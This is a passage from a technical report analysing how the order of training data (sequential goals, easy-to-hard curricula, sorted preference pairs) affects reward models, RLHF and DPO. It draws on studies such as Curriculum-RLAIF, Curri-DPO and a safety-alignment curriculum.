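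Annotators who disagree create a similar conflict in preference data. Suppose one group prefers short answers, another prefers detailed ones, and both label the same kinds of pairs. If their labels arrive in separate blocks, the result predicts that the reward model will favor the preferences of the group that came last. Labels could arrive this way when a company changes its labeling guidelines or hires new contractors. If both groups' labels are spread evenly through the data, reordering it should have little effect.

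A small calculation with the reward-model loss shows the same tendency. Suppose five annotators from group A label a pair of responses one way and five from group B label it the other way. The margin starts at 0, the step size is 1, and each label moves the margin by its gradient weight. If all of A's labels come first, the final model gives A's preferred response a 24% chance of winning. If the labels alternate, starting with A, the chance is 43%, much closer to the true split of 50%. This compromise is reasonable for a reward model, because a margin near zero correctly indicates that people disagree, but a model that writes an answer has to choose either "12" or "twelve".

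Marking the source could also work for preferences. If the input includes the guidelines or group of annotators a label came from, the reward model can learn each source's standard. The developer then has to decide which standard to apply when scoring new responses.

These are predictions, because Chen and colleagues tested no preference data. They also constructed every conflict that showed the effect. Such conflicts seem to be rare in real mathematics data. Two independently labeled public datasets shared 92,359 problems, and their answers followed different conventions in only 9 of them. Preference data is probably less consistent, since annotators often differ in taste.

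### Helpfulness and harmlessness in sequence

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, because a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model with DPO on each goal alone and on one after the other, in both orders. They measured harmlessness as the percentage of responses to dangerous requests that a safety classifier judged harmless, and helpfulness as a win rate.

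| DPO training | Harmless | Helpful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 50.0 | 48.4 |
| Harmlessness only | 90.4 | 35.9 | 63.1 |
| Helpfulness only | 38.5 | 77.2 | 57.9 |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 75.1 | 62.4 | 68.7 |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 66.5 | 72.3 | 69.4 |

Training on either goal alone made the model worse at the other. Training on both in sequence improved both, but each by less than training on that goal alone. The model did better on whichever goal came last, as expected from the experiments with conflicting conventions.

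The table does not settle which sequence is better overall, because *OrthAlign* reports two different averages for what appears to be the same run. The last row comes from the paper's main results, but its section on training order gives an average of 64.4. Ending with harmlessness is better by about 4 points if we use 64.4, but worse by less than 1 point if we use the average in the table.

Lin and colleagues designed a method to reduce such forgetting. It finds the directions in the model's weights that matter most to the first goal and restricts training on the second goal to the remaining directions. This raised the average score to 79.6 when helpfulness was trained last and 77.3 when harmlessness was trained last, and they conclude that the method is robust to order. However, the balance between the two goals still differed with order, as the helpfulness score was 71.1 in one sequence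 and 61.9 in the other.

Training on one goal after another does not always cause forgetting, even without a special method to prevent it. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to pairs of goals from four preference datasets, in both orders, and tested both goals after each stage. They measured accuracy as the percentage of held-out preference pairs on which training moved the model toward the preferred response, compared with the original model, so 50% means no overall change.

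| Dataset and sequence | First goal after stage 1 | First goal after stage 2 | Second goal after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 67.0 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 66.1 | 55.4 | 59.7 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 | 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 | 83.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 95.6 | 95.9 | 58.7 |

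In the first four rows, the second stage lowered the score on the first goal by 6 to 11 points. In the last row, the score did not fall, and the average margin on the harmlessness pairs grew. The harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF give a much stronger signal than those in HH-RLHF, which may be why later training did not weaken the preference.

The order of the two goals had little effect on the average of their final scores, which differed by about 2 points on HH-RLHF and half a point on HelpSteer2. Training on a goal last did not always give it a higher score. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness ended up slightly higher when it came first.

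The two studies explain forgetting differently. Lin and colleagues attribute it to interference between overlapping updates for different goals. Bhandari and colleagues measured the angle between the two goals' gradients during the second stage and found the gradients almost perpendicular in every setting, including those with forgetting. They conclude that direct opposition between the goals is probably not the main cause. However, even a small overlap could add up over many steps. The gradient for a goal also becomes small once the model has learned it, so its direction may be a poor guide to how much a large change in the weights would harm performance on that goal.

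Neither comparison of orders includes a model trained on a shuffled mixture of the two goals, so the comparisons can show that later training erodes an earlier preference, but not how much of that loss mixing would prevent. DPO may also hide some of the erosion. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, the second stage used the model from the end of the first as its reference, which somewhat discourages the model from moving away from what it had already learned. Ordinary reward-model training has no reference model, so it lacks this constraint.

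### Reward models trained in stages

Some developers train reward models on one dataset after another. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes a reward model trained first on about 4 million lower-quality preference samples and then on about 350,000 high-quality ones. The developers went through the first set only once, because accuracy collapsed when a reward model saw the same data a second time. They also moved samples to the first stage if an ensemble of models disagreed with the human annotators' labels.

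Putting the most trusted data last makes sense if the model is influenced most by what it saw most recently. But the second stage also used smaller batches and a peak learning rate less than a tenth of the first stage's, and the report gives no result for training on the two sets mixed together. So the reward model's score of 92.7% on RewardBench, a standard test, doesn't show whether the order helped.

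In *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA's Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model from an ordinary 72-billion-parameter chat model and another from WorldPM, a version of a similar model that had already trained on 15 million preference pairs. Both then trained on the same 82,000 pairs. The large early block of preference data put the WorldPM version ahead early in training, but the ordinary one caught up and finished slightly higher on RewardBench, at 95.2% against 94.1%. This is weak evidence about mixing, since the two models trained on different amounts of preference data.

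Forgetting can be a more direct problem when a reward model has to adapt to a new person. *FLoRA* (2025) studies robots that learn tasks, such as closing a drawer, from people's preferences between short recordings of behavior. When a new user wants the task done in a different style, fine-tuning can make the reward model forget what it learned about the task. *FLoRA* proposes learning the new style through a small low-rank adjustment to the reward model.

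These examples don't settle whether training in blocks or mixing the data works better. A direct test would train one reward model on two preference datasets in sequence and another on the same pairs shuffled together, with the same learning-rate schedule, then measure each model's accuracy on both kinds of data.

### Reinforcement learning one domain at a time

Training in sequence worked well in Wang and colleagues' main experiment, which used reinforcement learning to improve language models in one domain after another. They started with RLHF, then moved on to precise instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. The table shows results for their 8-billion-parameter model through this sequence. IFEval tests whether a response obeys exact instructions, such as a word limit, and Arena-Hard tests whether a judge likes the response.

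| After | Arena-Hard | IFEval | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Code (LiveCodeBench v6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| All stages | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 |

The model kept most of what it gained at each stage. Its Arena-Hard score fell by only about 2 points over four further stages, and its mathematics performance held up through the later training on code. The exception was its IFEval score, which dropped by more than 20 points during RLHF and then recovered when the model trained directly on instructions.

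Wang and colleagues suggest several reasons why reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than supervised training. The model learns from its own responses, so it keeps producing and reinforcing old behaviors that still earn rewards. It also learns to raise its reward instead of copying an exact target text, which lets it keep more of its existing behavior. The domains mostly reward the same qualities, such as accuracy and brevity, and the team kept the prompts in different domains as distinct as possible. They did not test these explanations separately.

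The drop in IFEval fits this account. The reward model favored qualities that people like, which sometimes conflicted with following an instruction exactly, and the RLHF prompts resembled those in IFEval. Early attempts at training on instructions also lowered the Arena-Hard score, because a program that only checks the word count gives full marks to a bad summary of the right length. For one group of models, the researchers solved this by combining the two goals in a single reward. A response that broke the instructions got 0, and one that obeyed them got 1 plus a bonus between 0 and 1 based on its reward model score.

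Only some of these protections apply to training a reward model. A reward model learns from fixed responses with fixed labels and does not generate its own data, so nothing reinforces old preferences once their pairs stop appearing. It can still be protected when different kinds of data reward the same qualities or involve clearly different prompts. That matches the mathematics experiments, where blocking changed a model's answers most when the two halves conflicted on the same inputs.

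The best order can change from one model to the next, even within the same project. Wang and colleagues tried instruction-following training before RLHF and got much worse results. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes the successor model, puts instruction following first. With the new reward model, RLHF barely affected instruction following, but instruction-following training still made judges like the responses less. It therefore made sense to run RLHF afterward to reverse that loss.

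The successor also mixes domains that do not conflict. One stage combines multiple-choice science questions, software tool use and structured output, and the developers saw no loss on any of their tests from training on them together. The rest of the sequence still caused some forgetting. To reverse it, they added a stage in which the model learns each domain from whichever of its own earlier versions had scored best in it.

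## Reward models trained from easy to hard pairs: the Curriculum-RLAIF experiments

*Curriculum-RLAIF* is the first study described in this report to train an ordinary reward model on one set of preference pairs in several orders. Lin and colleagues generated pairs of graded difficulty and trained reward models on them from easy to hard, then in other orders. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a version of RLHF in which a language model labels the pairs instead of people.

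### Labels and scores on hard pairs

Lin and colleagues first checked whether AI labels are worse on hard pairs. They drew 500 pairs from OpenAI's summarization dataset at each of four levels of human confidence (2, 4, 6 and 8 on a nine-point scale). LLaMA-3.3-70B, which later labeled their training data, picked the better summary in each pair. As human confidence fell, the model agreed with the human labels less often, and a reward model trained on AI labels in the usual way scored the pairs less accurately.

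These declines probably overstate the AI's errors, because every disagreement with the human label counts as an AI error, and people presumably make more mistakes when they report low confidence. Suppose people pick the better summary 95% of the time on clear pairs and 70% of the time on doubtful ones, while an AI judge is right 90% of the time on both. If their errors are independent, agreement falls from 86% on clear pairs to 66% on doubtful ones, even though the judge's accuracy is the same. The results show that AI and human labels diverge on hard pairs, but not how many of the AI labels are wrong.

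Either way, a curriculum that ends with hard pairs probably also ends with the least reliable labels, and nothing in the experiments on mislabeled images supports putting those labels last.

### Pairs of graded difficulty

Measuring each pair's difficulty with a large reward model takes a lot of computation. Lin and colleagues instead control difficulty through the way they generate the responses. In random sampling, the base model answers the prompt alone. In guided sampling, the prompt also contains a hint that asks for a good or a bad response, such as "harmless response" or "harmful response". In their example, a user complains about a neighbor who plays loud music all night. The good hint produces a sympathetic response, and the bad hint produces one that insults the neighbor.

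Combining the responses gives four sets of pairs, which the reward model trains on in this order:

| Stage | Type of pair | Preferred response | Rejected response | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contrastive | Good hint | Bad hint | The hints |
| 2 | Bridging | No hint | Bad hint | The hints |
| 3 | Bridging | Good hint | No hint | The hints |
| 4 | Random | No hint | No hint | LLaMA-3.3-70B |

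A little algebra shows why the bridging pairs should fall in the middle. If responses with a good hint, no hint and a bad hint have average scores g, u and b, then

g − b = (g − u) + (u − b).

The average margin of a contrastive pair is the sum of the average margins of the two types of bridging pair. As long as unguided responses fall between the other two kinds of response in quality, both types of bridging pair have smaller average margins than contrastive pairs. Random pairs have no built-in difference. Lin and colleagues confirmed the progression with a large reward model. The gap between the model's scores for the two responses in a pair shrank from stage to stage, although neighboring stages overlapped considerably.

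Each stage uses a different quarter of the prompts, and only the last quarter needs an AI judge. The labels for the other three quarters are correct only if the base model followed the hints. When GPT-4o checked the bridging pairs, it preferred the response labeled worse in 11% to 15% of cases for Gemma-1-2B, 4% to 9% for LLaMA-3-8B and 1% to 3% for Qwen2.5-32B. Larger models follow the hints more reliably, so their bridging pairs have more accurate labels.

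### Results against ordinary RLAIF

Lin and colleagues used these three base models, with 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters, on three tasks: giving harmless replies, giving helpful replies and summarizing Reddit posts. They trained a reward model for each combination and used it to train a policy with PPO. GPT-4o then compared the policy's responses with the base model's on 1,000 prompts. The main baseline, conventional RLAIF, used the same number of pairs, all of them random pairs with AI labels.

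The win rates below are averages of five runs. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the reward model agreed with human labels.

| Base model and method | Win rate: harmless | Win rate: helpful | Win rate: summaries | Accuracy: harmless | Accuracy: helpful | Accuracy: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, conventional | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2B, curriculum | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
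| LLaMA 8B, conventional | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA 8B, curriculum | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 32B, conventional | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | – | – | – |
| Qwen 32B, curriculum | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | – | – | – |

The curriculum raised the win rate by 4 to 9 points and accuracy by 3 to 9 points. Lin and colleagues found that accuracy improved at every level of human confidence, with the largest gains on the hardest pairs, which had confidence scores of 2 and 4. Three quarters of the curriculum's training pairs were easier than the baseline's, so the reward model improved on hard pairs without training on more of them. Cleaner labels, a wider range of responses and the easy-to-hard order could each have helped.

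A policy can have a high win rate against the base model even when its reward model is inaccurate, so win rates are an indirect measure of how well a reward model generalizes. Constitutional AI, an early form of RLAIF and one of the other baselines, uses written principles to label the pairs. With Gemma, its reward model agreed with human labels on harmlessness only 55% of the time, barely above chance, but the resulting policy beat the base model in 79% of comparisons.

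The curriculum also seemed to protect the policy's general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, conventional RLAIF lowered scores by 1.4 to 1.6 points, while the curriculum raised them by 0.1 to 1.8. Lin and colleagues suggest that hard, noisy pairs early in training disrupt a model's existing knowledge. But those pairs train the reward model, and the policy's separate weights change only later, during PPO, so any protection must come from the finished reward model's rewards.

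### Changing the order of the stages

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of order by rearranging the stages while keeping the same four types of pairs. The table shows the policy's win rate against the base model.

| Base model | Order of stages | Harmless | Helpful | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Easy to hard | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 2B | Random | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2B | Hard to easy | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
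| LLaMA 8B | Easy to hard | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA 8B | Random | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA 8B | Hard to easy | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | Easy to hard | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 32B | Random | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 32B | Hard to easy | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Easy-to-hard order beat random order by 6 to 8 points and hard-to-easy order by 6 to 13. The paper gives no error bars for this comparison, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference between 0.92 and 0.85 is about 1.4 points. Training runs also vary, by 1 to 4 points in the main results. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is about 2.8. A 7-point gap could occasionally arise by chance, but it is very unlikely to do so nine times in a row in the same direction.

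The bigger problem is that Lin and colleagues' "random" control shuffled the four stages, not the individual pairs, so the reward model still trained on one type of pair at a time. No condition mixes all four types throughout training, as an ordinary shuffle would. The experiments also lack the control that Wu and colleagues used for images, which introduced randomly chosen examples on the same schedule as the curriculum.

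Rearranging the stages also changes what the reward model sees last. Random pairs consist of unguided responses from the base model, which are close to what the policy writes when PPO begins. Easy-to-hard order therefore ends with the kind of text that the reward model will soon score. Hard-to-easy order ends with contrastive pairs, in which a crude signal such as an insult can be enough to identify the worse response. Only 6 of the 24 possible orders of four stages end with the random pairs. If recent training has the most influence, as in the experiments with conflicting answer formats, easy-to-hard order could perform best because of its last stage alone. Keeping the random pairs last and rearranging the other three stages would test this.

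The learning-rate schedule for reward-model training could also matter, but Lin and colleagues, who took their settings from an earlier method, do not describe it. If the rate fell steadily to zero, the four quarters of the run would account for 44%, 31%, 19% and 6% of the total step size. The random pairs would then get 6% in easy-to-hard order and 44% in hard-to-easy order. Reversing the stages would therefore change the order and also give the AI judge's mistakes about seven times as much weight. A constant learning rate would avoid this problem.

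One other condition did mix pairs, starting with only contrastive pairs and replacing them with random pairs in steps of 20 percentage points. For LLaMA, it reached win rates of 0.86, 0.91 and 0.88, which fell between the random and easy-to-hard stage orders on two of the three tasks and equaled random order on harmlessness. But it left out the bridging pairs, so its lower scores could come from the missing pairs rather than the mixing. Another variant generated a good and a bad response by revising a first answer. It did better than gradual mixing in eight of nine comparisons, but it also used different pairs.

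Lin and colleagues also do not report reward-model accuracy for each order. A reward model with only 55% accuracy can produce a policy that usually beats the base model, so the win rates cannot show how much each order raised or lowered accuracy.

### Separating order from better pairs

Two other sets of results help separate the effect of order from the effect of better pairs. Lin and colleagues trained reward models on random pairs sorted by the distance between the two scores, then applied the same sorting to a mixture of all four pair types. They measured this distance in two main ways. "Internal" sorting uses the reward model being trained to score the remaining pairs before each new stage, then selects the quarter with the largest distances. "External" sorting uses a separate reward model with 70 billion parameters.

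The table averages the published win rates over the three base models and three tasks.

| Pairs | Order | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | Not sorted (conventional RLAIF) | 0.873 |
| Random only | External sorting | 0.884 |
| Random only | Internal sorting | 0.902 |
| Contrastive only | Not sorted | 0.854 |
| All four types | External sorting | 0.910 |
| All four types | Internal sorting | 0.928 |
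| All four types | Stages from easy to hard | 0.934 |
| All four types | Stages in random order | 0.866 |
| All four types | Stages from hard to easy | 0.831 |

The first three rows are the closest to a comparison of sorted and shuffled data. Sorting random pairs raised the average win rate by 1.1 points with the external model and by 2.9 points with internal scores. Switching from random pairs to all four types added another 2.6 points with either sorting method. The full curriculum beat conventional RLAIF by 6.1 points, so sorting random pairs accounts for between a fifth and a half of its advantage, and using all four types accounts for roughly another two fifths.

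Even the benefit of sorting was inconsistent. With external sorting, LLaMA did 3 points worse than with conventional RLAIF on both harmlessness and helpfulness, and 4 points better on summaries. Internal sorting never did worse than conventional training, but its benefit shrank from 4.7 points for Gemma to 2.3 for LLaMA and 1.7 for Qwen. This decline fits the theory that larger networks gain less from a curriculum, but much of it is a ceiling effect, because Qwen lost fewer comparisons under conventional RLAIF and so had less room to improve. Internal sorting prevented 27% of the comparisons lost under conventional RLAIF for Gemma and 19% for each of the other two models.

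Easy-to-hard stages beat randomly ordered stages by an average of 6.9 points, more than the curriculum's entire lead over conventional RLAIF. With the stages in random order, the supposedly better pairs did slightly worse than random pairs alone. In hard-to-easy order, they did worse than either contrastive or random pairs alone. So a large part of the 6.9-point gap probably comes from the harm done by ordering the stages badly, and only the rest from the benefit of starting with easy pairs.

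Li and colleagues found a smaller drop of this kind in their work on two kinds of difficulty in DPO. Randomly dividing the training pairs into stages gave a score of 8.08, compared with 8.15 for ordinary DPO, and they suspect the artificial boundaries between stages caused the drop. The jumps between stages are larger in Lin and colleagues' work because their stages contain different types of pair, whereas Li and colleagues' random stages had similar contents.

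The most useful condition to add would be one that shuffles all four types of pair together. If the better pairs add the same 2.6 points in shuffled data as in sorted data, this condition would score about 0.90, and easy-to-hard order would lead it by around 3.5 points instead of 7. This estimate is rough because the value of these pairs could depend on their order.

Precise sorting seems unnecessary. The hand-built stages overlap in difficulty much more than the internally sorted ones, yet they did equally well. Lin and colleagues suggest that some variety within each stage may help the reward model generalize. A developer could therefore mix difficulty levels considerably while keeping a general progression from easy to hard.

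### Two reward-model experiments with ordinary training as a control

*RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a narrower study that includes the shuffled control Curriculum-RLAIF lacks. The researchers trained a language model to translate English into signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements about timing, such as that a car's rear brake must come on within two seconds if the radar detects an obstacle while the car is in reverse. They also trained four reward models from LLaMA 3-8B with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, each to judge one quality of a formula, such as whether it included the right variables.

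To make preference pairs, they scored several candidate formulas for the same sentence. For three of the qualities, they compared each candidate with the known correct formula. For the fourth, sameness of meaning, they translated the candidate back into English and measured its similarity to the original sentence. They then trained each reward model on the pairs in three orders and measured how often it picked the better formula. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over two datasets.

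| Quality judged | Easy to hard | Shuffled | Hard to easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right variables | 79.3 | 76.2 | 73.9 |
| Same meaning as the sentence | 81.3 | 77.6 | 75.3 |
| Suitable length | 80.4 | 76.1 | 73.3 |
| Similarity to the correct formula | 83.1 | 78.4 | 76.8 |

Easy-to-hard order beat shuffled order in all eight combinations of reward model and dataset, by 2.9 to 4.7 points. Shuffled order beat hard-to-easy order by 1.5 to 3.1 points. Fang and colleagues calculated the labels, so the difficulty of the hard pairs did not come from annotators being unsure. Easy-to-hard order can apparently help even when the labels contain little noise.

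This is the clearest evidence for easy-to-hard order in an explicit reward model, but Fang and colleagues do not report how much these accuracies vary between seeds. They trained for five passes but do not say whether each pass used the same order. The task is also very different from judging open-ended conversation, where no formula determines the right answer.

Their measures of difficulty also differ from the margin. For two of the reward models, they sorted by the length of the correct formula or the number of basic conditions in it. For the other two, they used the average similarity of a sentence's candidate formulas to the sentence or to the correct answer. These measures describe the problem or the whole set of candidates, not how hard it is to tell two particular candidates apart, so a pair can count as easy even if its two formulas are almost equally good.

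Sorting by such measures also tends to keep pairs from the same sentence close together, while shuffling scatters them. The InstructGPT researchers found that grouping pairs by prompt made their reward model more accurate, so grouping might explain some of the lead that easy-to-hard order has over shuffled data. It can't explain all of it, because hard-to-easy order groups the pairs in the same way and did worst.

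In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues provide evidence from ordinary conversations. Their full method trains two reward models that filter each other's data, but they also trained a single model on all the pairs, re-sorting them by margin before each pass. The models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on the HH-RLHF dialogue data. The scores below come from RewardBench, whose pairs are from other sources. The researchers also reversed some training labels at random to test the effect of noise.

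| Labels reversed | Standard training | Sorting only | Filtering only | Sorting and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 77.6 |
| 20% | 65.8 | 72.6 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| 40% | 64.4 | 71.5 | 72.3 | 74.4 |

Sorting alone improved on standard training by about 7 points. When combined with filtering, it added only 2.1 to 2.6 points, so the benefits of the two methods seem to overlap. These gains are on unfamiliar pairs, a stricter test than the one Fang and colleagues used. However, the scores have no error bars, and a 7-point gain from order alone is large compared with most results in language models.

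The gain from sorting was almost the same at every noise level (7.2, 6.8 and 7.1 points). If sorting helped mainly by moving mislabeled pairs to the end of each pass, the gain should have grown as Zhang and colleagues reversed more labels. They argue that in the full method, sorting keeps the two reward models similarly capable, so that each can judge the other's data, but this cannot explain why sorting also helped a model training alone.

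### Generative and process reward models

Generative reward models write out an assessment before giving a score, so their training data contain reasoning to imitate as well as a verdict. In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained such models to evaluate responses in 72 languages. They fine-tuned the models on 100,000 examples of reasoning by a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, and compared several orders for the examples, including randomly shuffled, English first, and sorted by difficulty. Easy-to-hard order did best on the validation set of HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset.

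They defined difficulty mainly by how consistently a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, had solved each example in earlier attempts, and broke ties by length. They had already removed the examples it solved every time, so even the first examples in the curriculum were not trivial. This suggests that easy-to-hard order can help without very easy pairs, although choosing the best of several orders on one validation set probably exaggerates the lead of easy-to-hard order.

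The result may not carry over to reward models that only output a score. Anugraha and colleagues trained their models to predict the next token of a written assessment, not to widen the margin between two responses' scores. Their experiment is closer to fine-tuning on worked solutions, where the best order varied with the model and the difficulty measure. Sorting may also have changed the mix of sources during training. Anugraha and colleagues kept every example from some smaller datasets but favored hard examples from two large ones, on general knowledge and safety, so those two probably made up a larger share of the later data.

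A process reward model scores the steps of a task instead of only the result. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) describes one for robots that handle objects. The model compares two moments in a task and estimates how much progress the robot has made or lost between them. Large changes are easy to see, so training starts with the 40% of examples with the largest changes, then moves to small changes and cases with none. The developers sort the examples within each family of pairs so that the most common family doesn't dominate the selection.

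They also replay earlier material, which no other curriculum in this section does. Each of the two stages has 200,000 examples, and a quarter of those in the second stage show large changes again. Examples with large changes therefore make up 250,000 of the 400,000 training examples, or 62.5%, compared with 40% of the available data. A shuffled control would need the same 62.5% share to isolate the effect of order. A plain shuffle of all the available data would contain a larger share of hard examples, so the proportions alone could explain any difference in performance.

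## Ordering preference pairs in direct preference optimization

Most experiments that sort preference pairs by difficulty use DPO. *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences* (Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues, 2024) introduced Curri-DPO, which sorts pairs of text responses. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that sorts pairs of generated images.

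DPO measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, which an ordinary reward model does not have. Curri-DPO sorts the pairs and also changes the reference model during training, as do several later methods, so it is often unclear how much of an improvement comes from the order.

### Curri-DPO

Pattnaik and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from each of two datasets that have four rated responses per prompt. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, and people rated those in OpenAssistant, a collection of crowd-written conversations. For each prompt, the researchers paired the best response with the worst (an easy pair), the third-best (medium) and the second-best (hard). They trained on all the easy pairs first, then the medium, then the hard.

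Every prompt contributes one pair to each round, so this sorting method does not group the data by topic. However, it ranks pairs only within a prompt, so an "easy" pair from one prompt can be harder than a "hard" pair from another.

The first round used the language model before preference training as the reference model, and each later round used the model from the end of the previous round. The table compares this procedure with two alternatives that used the same pairs. The MT-Bench column gives GPT-4's grades, out of 10, for answers to a set of 80 two-part questions. The other columns give win rates against the model before preference training, on the 218 WizardLM prompts and on held-out prompts from each dataset.

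| Training data | Order | Reference model | MT-Bench | WizardLM | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Shuffled | Fixed | 6.91 | 74.7 | 79.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Easy to hard | Fixed | 6.94 | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Easy to hard | Updated | 7.43 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| OpenAssistant | Shuffled | Fixed | 5.44 | 65.2 | 62.4 |
| OpenAssistant | Easy to hard | Fixed | 5.36 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
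| OpenAssistant | Easy to hard | Updated | 5.71 | 81.8 | 75.9 |

With a fixed reference model, sorting the pairs into rounds raised win rates by 3 to 7 points and left MT-Bench scores about the same. Updating the reference model then added another 5 to 14 points to win rates and 0.35 to 0.49 to MT-Bench scores. Most of the improvement came with the updates. But the experiment has no run with shuffled pairs and an updated reference model, so it is unclear whether the updates would have worked as well without sorting.

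Even the gain of 3 to 7 points may not be due to order, because the shuffled runs made three passes over the pooled pairs, while the sorted runs seem to have made one pass over each set. Pattnaik and colleagues also tried a single continuous run through the sorted pairs with a fixed reference model. On UltraFeedback, it had lower win rates than the shuffled run. This result is hard to interpret because the paper describes the run as sorted in one place and as randomly batched in another.

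The best evidence on whether easy or hard pairs should come first comes from training a 13-billion-parameter model on the same pairs in both orders. Hard-to-easy order scored 6.98 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.05 for easy-to-hard, and its win rates were 3 to 5.5 points lower. Hard-to-easy order also did no better than ordinary DPO on the easy pairs alone.

Differences of this size need repeated training runs to confirm, because scores can change a lot from one round to the next. When Pattnaik and colleagues extended the curriculum to all six possible pairs per prompt, the MT-Bench scores after rounds two, three and four were 7.26, 6.98 and 7.46. The 0.48-point rise between rounds three and four is about as large as the full method's lead over shuffled training.

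### The effect of a new reference model

A DPO margin measures change relative to the reference model, so all margins return to zero when the current model becomes the new reference. A pair with a margin of 2 has a gradient weight of 0.12 just before the reference is replaced and 0.50 just after. The model therefore starts learning again from kinds of pairs it already ranks correctly.

Updating also lets the policy move further from the original model. In the ideal case, each round multiplies the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β), where r is the reward that fits that round's pairs. After three rounds, the policy is

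π₃ ∝ π₀ · e^((r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/β).

If the three rewards are the same, the result is identical to one round of training with β a third as large. Real training stops before it reaches the ideal policy, so the effect should be smaller. Still, a comparison with ordinary DPO should include a run with a smaller β to check whether a looser constraint explains the improvement.

The sum in this formula is the same whichever round comes first. Order also makes no difference in the two-pair example if it uses DPO and updates the reference model between the pairs. Each pair then has a gradient weight of 0.50 when training reaches it, and both orders end at weights of (1, 0.25). With a fixed reference model, the weight on length differed by 0.09 between the two orders. Updating the reference model removes this difference because the first pair no longer affects the size of the second update.

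In a real network, earlier training also changes the internal features that later updates build on, so the order of the rounds can still matter. But the simple case shows that updating the reference model removes one of the ways order affects training, and therefore does not naturally complement sorting.

### Sorting with a fixed reference model

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* comes closest to separating the two changes. The researchers trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, starting from versions with their safety training removed. To measure difficulty, they had the base model answer each prompt and compared its answer with the safe and unsafe responses in the pair:

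difficulty margin = similarity to the safe response − similarity to the unsafe response.

A pair is easy if the model's own answer is already closer to the safe response. The researchers compared five training methods, with three seeds each. The table averages the results over the three models. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the safe response a higher probability. The last column shows the share of harmful answers to three sets of dangerous requests from other sources.

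| Order | Reference model | Accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Fixed | 86.2 | 23.5 |
| Easy to hard | Fixed | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| Random draws from a growing pool, easiest first | Fixed | 86.2 | 13.9 |
| Three stages from easy to hard, shuffled within each | Updated | 88.1 | 19.1 |
| Three stages from easy to hard, with a growing pool in each | Updated | 88.0 | 9.9 |

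The first two rows compare shuffled and sorted data, using the same pairs and a fixed reference model. Sorting changed accuracy by no more than half a point for any of the three models, but it reduced harmful answers in all nine combinations of model and test set. Some of these reductions are small compared with the variation between seeds. For one model and test set, the rate of harmful answers under shuffled training had a standard deviation of 10 points. Still, the reduction in all nine combinations suggests that order can affect behavior on unfamiliar prompts without affecting accuracy on familiar ones.

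The growing pool reduced harmful answers much more, but it also changed how often the model trained on each pair. The researchers let the pool grow with the square root of training time. Suppose that d is a pair's position in the sorted data, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The pair enters the pool after a fraction d² of the run, and with uniform sampling its expected number of uses, relative to the average pair, is

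∫ from d² to 1 of s^(−1/2) ds = 2(1 − d).

The easiest pairs therefore come up twice as often as average, and the hardest tenth about a tenth as often as average. This is close to removing the hardest pairs, so the improvement could come from the composition of the training data. Other DPO methods deliberately treat hard pairs differently. Gao and colleagues' SelectiveDPO drops them, and Pang and colleagues' MixDPO trains on them with a different loss.

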